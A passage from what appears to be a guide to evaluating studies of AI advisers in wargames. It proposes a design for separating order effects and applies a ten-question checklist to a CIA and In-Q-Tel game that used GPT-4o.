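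Organisers can separate these explanations if they save the advice from the original study. In the new study, they give some teams the saved advice and others the new model's advice, and half of each group see it before making their own judgement. If the saved advice now produces a different order effect with similar players, people's habits have probably changed. If the saved advice produces the same order effect as before but the new advice doesn't, the difference comes from the advice. If the order effect is the same in both groups, organisers have good reason to expect it with the next model too.

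### A checklist for reading someone else's game

The table applies ten questions to Brennan and colleagues' claim that their findings confirm "the potential for conversational AI to complement and enhance intelligence officers' tradecraft".

| Ask | Look for | The CIA and In-Q-Tel game |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim about? | The model, the people or the team, named clearly | The work of intelligence officers |
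| Who played? | People like those in the claim | Six people with varying AI experience; the article doesn't give their jobs |
| Did they reason as they would at work? | A comparison with real discussions or documents | Chat logs show what they asked, but there is no comparison with real work |
| What was the comparison? | Similar teams without the adviser | None; the earlier play-test also had AI assistants, on a different model |
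| Who decided which advice players got? | Random assignment | The players, who chose their own personas |
| How many independent teams played? | Enough to detect a plausible effect | One group, once |
| What did the organisers measure? | Decisions, and judgements before the advice | Satisfaction, use and whether the AI "seemed accurate" |
| Who judged the outcome? | People who didn't know which teams had AI | The article reports no judgement of the group's strategy |
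| Could the model have recited history? | Tests with altered facts | The scenario used invented country names; the article reports no such test |
| Has anyone repeated it? | Another scenario and a newer model | The article reports no repeat of the game |

The claim fails on most of these questions, although the game may have been a very good way to find what to study next. The evidence supports the smaller claim that most of the few survey respondents found GPT-4o helpful in one exercise.
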